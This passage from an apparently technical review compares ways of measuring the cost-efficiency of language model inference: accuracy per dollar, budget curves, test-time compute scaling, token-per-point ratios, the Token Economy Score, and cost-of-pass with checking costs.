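| Large, eight examples | 24 | $9.80 | 2.4 | 0.22 |

The most accurate configuration gets the lowest score, below even the small model with reasoning, the only dominated configuration. A ratio also doesn't show the size of the gain. If a change of wording raised the small model's accuracy by half a point, to 60.5%, and cost one extra cent per 1,000 queries, its ACE would be 4.5, the best by far. Dong and colleagues warn that both measures grow without limit as the cost approaches that of the small model.

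The published gains of AutoMix need the same care. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and GPT-4, its slope was 12% to 157% steeper than the mixing line, depending on the dataset. At the top figure, each extra dollar bought about 2.6 times as much accuracy as random mixing would, but the slope doesn't measure how many points the system gained. These figures are for a GPT-4 call that costs 200 times as much as a call to the small model. Aggarwal and colleagues found smaller gains when the two prices were closer, though many datasets still showed good gains at a ratio of ten.

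Even when two systems are both good, the one with the higher ACE can be the wrong choice. On GSM8K, Dong and colleagues compared their reactive system with ABC, which has the small model answer several times and calls the large one if the answers disagree. ABC scored 94.3% at a cost of 5.1 cents, and the reactive system scored 89.1% at 3.6 cents. Neither dominates the other, but the reactive system has the higher ACE, 1.89 against 1.75.

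Moving from the reactive system to ABC adds 5.2 points for 1.5 cents, or about 350 points per dollar. Replacing the small model with the large one adds 25 points for 10.3 cents, or about 240 points per dollar. Anyone who thinks the large model is worth its price over the small one should therefore be willing to pay for ABC, although ABC ranks second by ACE.

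## Accuracy at a fixed budget and cost at a fixed accuracy

A budget curve plots accuracy against the maximum cost allowed per query. For example, a developer who can spend at most $2.00 per 1,000 queries can use it to find the accuracy achievable within that budget.

One way to draw the curve of accuracy against budget is to list several configurations and plot the most accurate one that fits each budget. This gives the frontier as a staircase, which never falls because a developer with more money can still use the cheaper configuration. Another way is to plot the accuracy of one system as its budget increases, letting it reason for longer or try again. That curve can fall, because a model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

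### Four readings of the curve

A note that METR published in July 2026 describes several ways to turn such a curve into a single number. The table applies four of them to the staircase from the worked example:

| Metric | Definition | Worked example, per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spend | Accuracy at a chosen budget | $2.00 buys 80% |
| Score at the plateau | Accuracy once more spending barely helps | No plateau by $10.00 |
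| Spend at fixed score | Lowest cost that reaches a chosen accuracy | 70% costs $1.00 |
| Slope | Accuracy gained as spending grows | 10 points from $1.00 to $2.00 |

Most benchmark results are scores at a fixed spend, and which model scores higher can depend on the amount. At $1.00, the small model scores 70% and the large model is too expensive to answer every query. At $2.00, the large model leads 80% to 70%. METR points out that it also matters whether the limit applies to each query or to the average. A limit on each query cuts off the most expensive queries, while a limit on the average lets the system spend more on them.

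Cost at a fixed accuracy is useful to a developer who has to meet a quality requirement. It is undefined if the model never reaches the target, as with the small model at 80%. It can also jump when the target changes slightly. In the example, reaching 80% costs $2.00 and reaching 81% costs $10.00, or $4.00 if the developer mixes the two large-model configurations.

Whether a curve has a plateau depends on how a plateau is defined. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. Under this rule, a flat curve can gain at most 0.3 points over that doubling. The curve in the worked example gains four points between $5.00 and $10.00, so it has not reached a plateau.

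A slope is a good summary only if the curve has a regular shape. Accuracy may rise by the same number of points with each doubling of the budget, or by the same percentage. The worked example does neither. It gains 4.3 points per doubling up to $1.00, then 10, then 1.7. (METR's note also defines an expenditure-adjusted score, which requires a value for each correct answer and so belongs in a later section.)

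### Seven prompting methods at equal budgets

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared seven prompting methods at equal budgets. Their baseline was self-consistency, or voting over several reasoned answers. The other six were:

- multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own
- Reflexion, the reflect-and-retry method from the HumanEval tests
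- Plan and Solve, in which it writes a plan first
- Least to Most, in which it splits the question into easier ones
- Progressive Hints, in which it receives its earlier answers as hints
- Tree of Thoughts, in which it explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones

Wang and colleagues limited each method to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. Self-consistency could use 20 votes. Debate used 18 calls, with six agents over three rounds, and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. The tests used 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common sense and factual questions that take several steps to answer. The main tests were on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

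At equal budgets, the reported advantages of debate and Reflexion disappeared. Self-consistency beat both except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well. It also usually beat Plan and Solve, Least to Most and Progressive Hints, although Plan and Solve combined with voting did better on HotpotQA.

The debate results suggest a reason. In the first round, the six agents answer independently, so debate and self-consistency are the same method up to six calls. In later rounds, each agent's prompt includes the others' answers, which uses more tokens. The answers also became more alike from round to round, so a shared mistake could spread.

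The accuracy gained from independent votes is also limited. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority of 11 votes is right about 75% of the time, but if it has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. With enough votes, the system gets almost every question either consistently right or consistently wrong, so its budget curve levels off.

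The result can depend on the unit used to measure the budget. Wang and colleagues built a method that asked for four solutions in each call. It seemed to beat self-consistency when they measured the budget in calls, but never did when they measured it in tokens.

Tree of Thoughts was the main exception, on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. With GPT-4, it solved 76 of 100 puzzles. Ordinary prompting produced at least one correct answer in 100 attempts for only 56 of the puzzles, so a larger budget for voting could hardly have closed the gap. Tree of Thoughts cost $159.87 for the 100 puzzles. Using GPT-3.5 to judge the partial solutions reduced the cost to $33.53, and 72 puzzles were still solved. Judging with GPT-4 therefore cost about $32 for each of the four additional puzzles solved, compared with 47 cents per solved puzzle when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

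### Later tests of the same claim

With 100 questions per dataset and no margins of error, some of these differences could be due to chance. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks and three Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For every question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, which gave the whole budget curve for majority voting. Each method could then be compared with voting at exactly the method's own cost. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

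| Method | Tokens written | Accuracy | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reasoned answer | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflexion, always retrying | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer, three times in this test. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, it scored exactly the same as a single reasoned answer but used about five or six times as many tokens. No method was reliably better than voting with the same number of tokens in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. Mirzaei counted only output tokens, which favours methods that make the model reread its own work.

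Reflexion normally retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled every answer correct and never retried, so the method cost little more than a single answer. Mirzaei therefore added the version in the table, which always retries. An evaluator who hadn't recorded the cost of the normal version might have credited the smallest model's score to reflection, even though no reflection took place.

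Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and all three models are small. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, on questions that require combining several facts. They compared one model reasoning alone with five multi-agent designs and gave each the same number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, debate scored 37% on average and the single model 29%, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. With 500, the single model scored 39% and debate 38%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

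Equal budgets can be hard to enforce through an API. When Gemini answered in one call, its visible reasoning was much shorter than the requested limit. Multi-agent designs produced more visible reasoning because they made several calls. Two systems with the same limit may therefore have done different amounts of reasoning.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give a formula for the cost of communication. If a debating agent has a window of W tokens for reading and writing together, the number left for reasoning is

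W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where q is the length of the question, n the number of agents, m the length of each message and c a small overhead. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 and messages of 300, an agent in a group of six has only about 300 tokens left to reason with. A self-consistency vote has 1,800. Across 980 comparisons on five open models, self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93%, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The difference was largest with small windows and almost vanished with large ones, as the formula would suggest. None of these three studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

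### What larger budgets add

The methods above use a few thousand tokens. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied the effect of using millions. They ran six models on five benchmarks, five times per task under each of two feedback conditions, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models. The models could use tools on the tasks that needed them, submit up to 999 answers and, when a run grew too long, replace its earlier steps with a summary.

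The table gives the average gain from raising the limit above the one that evaluators typically use. The last column, calculated from the others, divides the gain by the number of doublings:

| Benchmark | Typical limit, tokens | New limit | Gain, points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
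| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so each problem is worth more than eight points. The gains on that benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely, with published ranges of about ±11 and ±10 points.

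Per doubling of the budget, scores on TerminalBench rose almost as much as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the new limit. The total gain on TerminalBench was small because its limit rose by only 37%. The measured gain depends as much on the starting budget as on the size of the increase. AISI's summary of the research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it measures from one million tokens. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. Every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing 625 times as many made almost no difference.

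### Repeated submissions and feedback

These curves depend on how the evaluator treats wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct, or a partial score on HealthBench.

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback lets a model guess until it is right, which would take at most four attempts on a four-option question. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, but the models still often used the extra budget on the exam for many short attempts, reaching most of their gain only after 12 or 13 attempts.

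A score that credits any correct submission is realistic only where answers can be checked in use, as with code that has tests. Without feedback, it overstates what a user would get, because the user wouldn't know which answer to choose. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

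The same number of tokens can also go into one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run with the full five million tokens solved 42% of questions on average. Splitting the budget into ten runs and counting a question as solved if any run succeeded raised this to 61%. On FrontierMath, the split raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored lower with ten runs than with one.

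### The case for publishing curves

In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that evaluators should publish performance as a curve over compute instead of as a single score.

The argument assumes that performance depends increasingly on inference compute as models improve. This is true on many benchmarks, but not on HealthBench. AISI found that newer models generally gained more from larger budgets. How the budget is used also matters, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget between several runs.

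A single score can conceal both what a model can do and how fast models are improving, and the evidence for this is strong in cybersecurity. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An evaluator using only the lower limit would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

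For safety, the argument also requires that someone would realistically spend so much. Brown wants AI companies to account for high spending in their preparedness frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. One of AISI's tests is a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At the large model's prices in the worked example, 30 million tokens would cost between $150 and $600, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. A test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens could miss that a model can carry out such an attack.

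If all three premises hold, a score taken where the curve is still rising is only a lower limit on what the model can do. That is a good reason to publish the curve, but there are practical difficulties.

Large budgets are expensive to test. Running one model five times on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with 30 million tokens per run, could take up to 15 billion tokens. At $5 per million, that is $75,000, although many runs would end early and caching would lower the bill. Measuring accuracy at smaller budgets adds little to this cost, because an evaluator can record when each long run first solved its task and calculate the other scores from those records. But METR warns that these scores match those from separate runs only if the model doesn't adapt its approach to its budget. A model given ten million tokens may use the first million to explore, and would do badly if stopped there. AISI is working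 on ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs.

A curve also shows performance under only one testing procedure. The results from repeated submissions show that feedback, scoring rules and how a budget is divided can each change the score by ten points or more. A curve published without these details would, like a single score, omit conditions that affect the result.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

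Budget curves usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which each equal step multiplies the cost by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this makes progress look better than it is, because a straight upward line means that the cost has to grow exponentially for accuracy to keep rising at the same rate. If accuracy rises by five points with each tenfold increase in spending, reaching 90% costs 10,000 times as much as reaching 70%. The average gain of 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam looks less impressive given that it took 78 times the usual budget.

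Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3, which scored far higher than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. No two versions of the models on the published chart had the same budget, and the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. So although the chart seemed to show a sudden leap, readers couldn't tell from it how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from spending more.

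Ord proposes testing old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost. If the whole curve shifts left on a logarithmic cost axis, every score has become cheaper by the same factor. A steeper curve or a higher plateau is better evidence of progress, because the new model can then reach scores that the old one could reach only at enormous cost or not at all. Ord is criticizing how people read the charts, not the practice of publishing curves, and a logarithmic axis is still practical when budgets range from thousands of tokens to millions.

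### The falling price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the spend at a fixed score falls. They combined the token counts from benchmark runs with the lowest prices available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to models that no earlier model had dominated:

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

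The second term adjusts for accuracy, so c gives the change in cost over time at the same score. The cost fell by these factors each year:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

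A factor below 1 means a rise, so the software data are consistent with no fall. The rate of decline also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the researchers estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. Their broad definition of algorithms includes better training data, so some of the saving at inference may reflect more spending on training. A later section covers this trade-off.

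The best performance can become more expensive even as the price of matching older scores falls. Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and generated longer reasoning. Suppose all prices in the worked example fell to a tenth, and a new configuration reached 90% for $30 per 1,000 queries. Reaching 84% would then cost $1 instead of $10, but a developer who always uses the most accurate configuration would pay $30 instead of $10.

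The cost of reaching a fixed score also can't measure progress to a score that no earlier model could reach at any price. To measure that progress, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how accuracy changed with cost held constant. Among the undominated models, a score of 50% on GPQA-Diamond would rise to about 79% after a year if spending followed its actual trend, but to only 66% if spending stayed the same. By this estimate, about half of the progress came with higher spending. The estimate depends on which models it includes. Among the seven models that set records, adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate of progress, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of money.

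## Accuracy per token and cost per correct answer

To get a single number from a budget curve, a developer first has to choose a budget or a target accuracy. Dividing cost by accuracy gives each configuration one number without either choice, which makes ratios convenient for sorting a leaderboard.

An average ratio divides a configuration's total cost by its accuracy, while a marginal ratio divides the extra cost of one configuration over another by the extra accuracy. (The incremental benefit per cost, from the section on frontiers, is the reciprocal of a marginal ratio.) In the worked example, the small model with eight examples uses 1,850 tokens to score 70%, an average of 26 tokens per point. Without examples, it scores 60% with 250 tokens. Adding the examples therefore takes 1,600 more tokens to gain ten points, a marginal ratio of 160 tokens per point.

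| Addition | Points gained | Extra tokens per point | Extra cost per point, per 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight examples, small model | 10 | 160 | $0.08 |
| Reasoning, small model | 18 | 108 | $0.22 |
| Eight examples, large model | 4 | 400 | $2.00 |

Reasoning improves the small model's accuracy more per token, but the examples improve it more per dollar because they add input tokens, which are cheaper than the output tokens that reasoning adds.

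### Token Cost

Sypherd and colleagues call the number of tokens per percentage point of accuracy Token Cost, and report its average and marginal values for three models and three benchmarks. The average was 5.0 tokens per point for the least accurate prompting method and 119.4 for the most accurate. The marginal value was 65.3 tokens per added point when moving from a bare question to worked examples with reasoning. Moving from there to self-consistency with ten chains took 6,701.8 tokens per added point, about a hundred times as many.

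These token counts are again characters divided by four, which is good enough here because the models had no hidden reasoning. The researchers excluded empty and extremely long outputs from the counts, including answers in which the model got stuck in a loop, even though a customer would have to pay for those answers. For one combination of model, prompt and benchmark, this removed 8.6% of the outputs.

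The figure of 6,701.8 is imprecise. It is the mean of nine ratios, one for each model and benchmark, and the largest comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, where self-consistency used 6,942 extra tokens and raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about 17,000 tokens per point. Each of the two accuracies has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the true gain could easily be zero, which would make the ratio infinite. Dividing the total extra tokens by the total gain in points gives about 3,900 tokens per point. The same calculation for the first step gives about 50, so the second step still uses nearly 80 times as many extra tokens per point.

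The first step also combines two changes. Adding "Let's think step by step" alone produced three quarters of the total gain, at about 9 tokens per point, and the worked examples produced the rest, at about 174 tokens per point. A marginal ratio between two distant configurations can therefore hide large differences in tokens per point among the changes that separate them.

Sorting by marginal Token Cost can also mislead, because the ratio is negative when extra tokens lower accuracy. Adding three examples without reasoning to the prompt cut the Llama model's accuracy on BBH from 51.1% to 35.4% and used 253 more tokens. That is −16 tokens per point, which would put this prompt first in a table sorted from lowest to highest.

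### Short answers and high rankings

Average ratios have a more basic fault. They favour a configuration that uses very few tokens, even if it is usually wrong. Sypherd and colleagues give the extreme example of the prompt "Output (B)" on a multiple-choice test with four options. If the correct answers are evenly distributed, it scores 25% with about four tokens, or 0.16 tokens per percentage point, far fewer than any real method in their experiments.

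The fault affects published rankings too. Du, Han and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, compared 16 models on mathematics and programming problems. They selected the 200 problems in each field on which the models' output lengths differed most, and divided each model's average output by its accuracy. These are five of the results in mathematics:

| Rank | Model | Output tokens | Accuracy | Tokens per point |
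|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 495 | 35% | 14.1 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 872 | 59% | 14.9 |
| 3 | Sky-T1-7B | 556 | 33% | 17.1 |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 2,336 | 73% | 32.2 |
| 7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,198 | 68% | 76.2 |

GPT-5 is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro and uses fewer than half the tokens, so no ratio is needed to see that it does better on both measures. Accuracy per token adds something only when one model is more accurate and the other uses fewer tokens. In that situation, GPT-4o ranks above GPT-5, although GPT-4o fails on two thirds of the problems and GPT-5 on about a quarter. In programming, Sky-T1-7B ranks second with 23% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth with 77%.

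Du and colleagues later replaced the ratio with a score that starts from accuracy and subtracts a penalty for length, so that a model could no longer rank highly just by being brief. On their newer problems, GPT-5.5 scored 86% at medium reasoning effort with 4,692 output tokens, and 26% with reasoning turned off and 260 tokens. The new score ranks the medium setting first of 37. The old ratio would have put GPT-5.5 without reasoning first, at 10 tokens per point. (The benchmark also includes small Qwen models that write more than large ones, which matters for comparisons across model sizes.)

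### The Token Economy Score

Wani and colleagues wanted to know whether reasoning is worth its tokens. Their Token Economy Score, or TES, compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't:

TES = percentage points gained ÷ (tokens generated with reasoning ÷ tokens generated without)

For the small model in the worked example, reasoning adds 18 points and multiplies the output by 40, from 50 tokens to 2,000. The score is 18/40, or 0.45. Wani and colleagues call reasoning highly efficient above 1, marginal between 0 and 1, and wasteful or harmful at 0 or below, so here it is marginal.

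The threshold of 1 means that one percentage point is worth one multiple of the baseline's output. They call this a "practitioner-centered convention" that users can adjust, but no single threshold suits all baselines. Suppose the small model wrote 500 tokens without reasoning instead of 50, and reasoning still added 1,950 tokens and 18 points. Output would grow only 4.9-fold, giving a score of 3.7. Reasoning would now count as highly efficient, even though the customer would still pay $3.90 extra per 1,000 queries for the same gain.

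Reasoning can still be worth its cost when the score is below 1. The $3.90 prevents 180 wrong answers, at about 2 cents each, and many users would pay that if they had no better model to switch to. The next section discusses the price of error, which is the most a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. A small change can also score better than a large one, as with ACE in the section on frontiers. For example, two extra points from a 10% longer answer would score 1.8.

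The formula counts only generated tokens, on the grounds that the benchmark mostly determines the input. This is reasonable for comparing reasoning on and off with the same prompt. It would be misleading for worked examples, because in the example they add 1,600 input tokens but leave the output at 50, so the formula would count no additional tokens.

Wani and colleagues calculated the score for 27 configurations on seven benchmarks, with between 9 and 13 matched pairs of models on each. The score averaged above 1 on competition mathematics, programming and instruction-following, and was low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which they classify as tests of recall. They conclude that the structure of a task predicts the benefit of reasoning better than its difficulty does. That is plausible, since extra thinking can't supply a missing fact, but high baseline accuracy also leaves less room for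 improvement. On CritPt, a research-level physics benchmark, baseline accuracy is close to zero, and a configuration can score well even when its accuracy is too low to be useful.

They also compared effort settings of the same model. Both scores in each row use the version without reasoning as the baseline:

| Model and benchmark | Effort | Change in accuracy | TES, lower effort | TES, higher effort |
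|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 8.05 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA-Diamond | high to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA-Diamond | high to max | −1.7 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | +2.4 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

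The score fell every time, even where accuracy rose, partly because of how it is calculated. If the higher setting doubles the tokens, the total gain over the baseline must also double for the score to stay the same, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. The accuracy column is better evidence of diminishing returns, though some of the changes are tiny. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 2.3-point change is less than one problem.

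The marginal score, which uses the lower setting as the baseline, is the relevant figure for deciding whether to raise the effort. For GPT-5.2 on AIME it was 1.02, so the increase in effort barely passed the test, although the overall score fell by more than half. On MMLU-Pro the marginal score was 0.26, because the higher setting generated almost six times as many tokens to gain 1.5 points.

### Cost-of-pass

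Token Cost and TES express efficiency in units with no direct meaning for a buyer. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a user would expect to spend to get one correct answer by trying again after every failure.

Let C be the cost of one attempt and R the chance that it succeeds. The user always pays C for the first attempt. With probability 1 − R it fails, and the user is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead. The expected total v is therefore

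v = C + (1 − R) × v

which gives

v = C ÷ R

A correct answer costs $2 on average if each attempt costs 50 cents and the success rate R is 25%. If the model can never solve the problem, R is zero and the cost per correct answer is infinite.

The derivation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user recognises a correct answer, at no cost, and stops. Independence fails at a temperature of zero, where a model given the same prompt again should repeat its first answer. The costs per 1,000 correct answers in the worked example are:

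| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | 60% | $0.20 | $0.33 |
| Small, eight examples | 70% | $1.00 | $1.43 |
| Small, with reasoning | 78% | $4.10 | $5.26 |
| Large, zero-shot | 80% | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Large, eight examples | 84% | $10.00 | $11.90 |

The configuration with the lowest cost-of-pass is always on the frontier, because any configuration that dominated it would have an even lower cost-of-pass. But it is usually near the cheap end of the frontier, and here it is the least accurate of the five configurations.

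### Models against a human expert

Erol and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six datasets, with up to 128 problems from each and eight attempts per problem. They also estimated what a qualified person would charge to solve one problem and assumed that this person would always be right. For GPQA-Diamond, they took $100 an hour and about 35 minutes per question, or $58. The frontier cost-of-pass of a problem is the cost of the cheapest option, whether a model or the expert. Averaged over each dataset, the results with the expert and the single best model available were:

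| Dataset | Expert alone | Best model | Expert and best model |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | Llama-3.1-8B | $0.00005 |
| BBQ (social bias) | $0.10 | GPT-4o | $0.006 |
| GSM8K | $3.50 | o3-mini | $0.11 |
| MATH-500 | $12 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 | $20 | o3-mini | $2.03 |
| GPQA-Diamond | $58 | o1 | $8.07 |

According to the paper's summary, lightweight models are most cost-effective for basic arithmetic, large models for knowledge, and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. But in its table, a reasoning model came first on GSM8K, which the paper classes as basic, and another came first on GPQA-Diamond, which it classes as knowledge.

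In the harder rows, most of the money goes to the expert. Running o3-mini on an AIME problem cost about 2 cents. Its $2.03 figure implies that it failed all eight attempts on three of the 30 problems, which then cost $20 each, or $2.00 when averaged over the dataset. This figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed wage. When Erol and colleagues repeated the analysis with Indian wages, it fell to $0.49. With American wages, o1 ($2.85) beat DeepSeek-R1 ($3.41) on AIME, but R1 ($0.84) beat o1 ($1.29) with Indian wages because failures cost less and o1's high price mattered more.

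As developers released new models between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These figures come from a curve that falls towards a fixed floor, and they apply only to the part of the cost above it. Since the expert's fee makes up most of the cost, the decline is probably due more to models solving problems they couldn't solve before than to cheaper tokens. It isn't directly comparable with the price declines that Gundlach and colleagues measured at a fixed score, because those didn't include human labour.

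### Lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, a model can get the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.9% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. But its frontier figure of $18.58 implies that it was right at least once in eight attempts on 87 of the 128 questions. Those questions then count as solved for a fraction of a cent each. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 46.5%, also has a frontier figure of $18.58.

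Erol and colleagues themselves demonstrate the problem with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that guesses at random. Its cost-of-pass on GPQA-Diamond was $0.0002, against $8.07 for o1. This exaggerates the gap, because the guesser's figure appears to assume a success rate of exactly one in four on every question and so never includes the cost of an expert. A random guesser would fail eight times in a row on about 10% of questions. Paying an expert $58 for each of those would raise its average cost to about $5.80, still lower than that of any of the ten models.

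In practice, someone who has eight different answers to a graduate physics question and no way to check them has not solved it, even if one of them is correct. Suggested ways to reduce the effect of luck include leaving guessers out of the comparison, shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time, or counting a problem as solved only after several successes in a row.

### Why voting does not pay

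When applied to the lightweight and large models, majority voting with three or four votes did not reduce the frontier cost-of-pass on any of the six datasets. Self-refinement reduced it by 24.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ and had no effect on the other four. TALE-EP, which has the model estimate how many tokens it needs and then keep to that budget, was the best of the techniques. It reduced the frontier cost-of-pass by 66.6% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, but by almost nothing on MATH-500.

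Erol and colleagues conclude that techniques of this kind rarely justify their cost. For voting, this follows from the definition of cost-of-pass. A vote among k answers can be right only if at least one of them is right, and the chance of that is at most k × R. The vote costs k times as much as one attempt, so its cost-of-pass can't be lower than C ÷ R. If the small zero-shot configuration had a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a vote among three answers would raise its accuracy to 64.8% and its cost per 1,000 correct answers from $0.33 to $0.93.

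Cost-of-pass is calculated as if every user can recognise a correct answer and stop at the first one. Voting is meant for users who can't, so the zero in the table is not evidence against voting where answers are hard to check. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that techniques that use more compute could be worthwhile where errors are very costly, and that generating votes in parallel takes little longer than generating a single answer.

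### The cost of checking

Unless software can test an answer automatically, a person or a second model has to check it, and this costs money on every attempt, including the failed ones. If a check costs v, the expected cost of a correct answer becomes

(C + v) ÷ R

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves the same formula for each step of a longer task, assuming a checker that never makes a mistake.

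Suppose a check costs 1 cent per answer, or $10 per 1,000:

| Configuration | Per 1,000 correct answers, free checks | Per 1,000 correct answers, 1-cent checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | $0.33 | $17.00 |
| Small, eight examples | $1.43 | $15.71 |
| Small, with reasoning | $5.26 | $18.08 |
| Large, zero-shot | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Large, eight examples | $11.90 | $23.81 |

The large zero-shot configuration is now the cheapest. It becomes cheaper than the small one once a check costs more than about half a cent, because the small model is less accurate and needs more checks per correct answer. Above about 16 cents a check, the large model with eight examples would be the cheapest. As checks become more expensive, the ranking by cost approaches the ranking by accuracy.

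A cent is a realistic price for checking an answer. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), verifying a citation with a single call to a language model costs cents, while rule-based tools do it for a fraction of a cent. Checking can also be most of the total cost. In a project described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), converting 1,802 files cost about $1.20 and judging the results cost about $3. Erol and colleagues left checking costs out of their main results, although their framework can include them.

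Because people cost more than software and tolerate fewer retries, *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) extends cost-of-pass with a limit on retries. It assumes that a human check costs $0.10 and a human-written answer costs $1. Suppose a company in the worked example tries each question once, has a person check the answer, and has a person write a new one if it is wrong. Its cost per question is C + $0.10 + (1 − R) × $1, which is $0.50 with the small zero-shot configuration and $0.27 with the large model and eight examples. The large model with eight examples therefore has the lowest cost per question of the five configurations, although it has the highest cost-of-pass.

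Checks can also accept wrong answers. If a check accepted every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, then in 100 attempts by the small zero-shot configuration it would accept 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted answers would be wrong. For the large model, 5% would be wrong. The cost per 1,000 correct answers would still be $17 for the small configuration and $15 for the large model, because this measure doesn't include the wrong answers that the user now believes.

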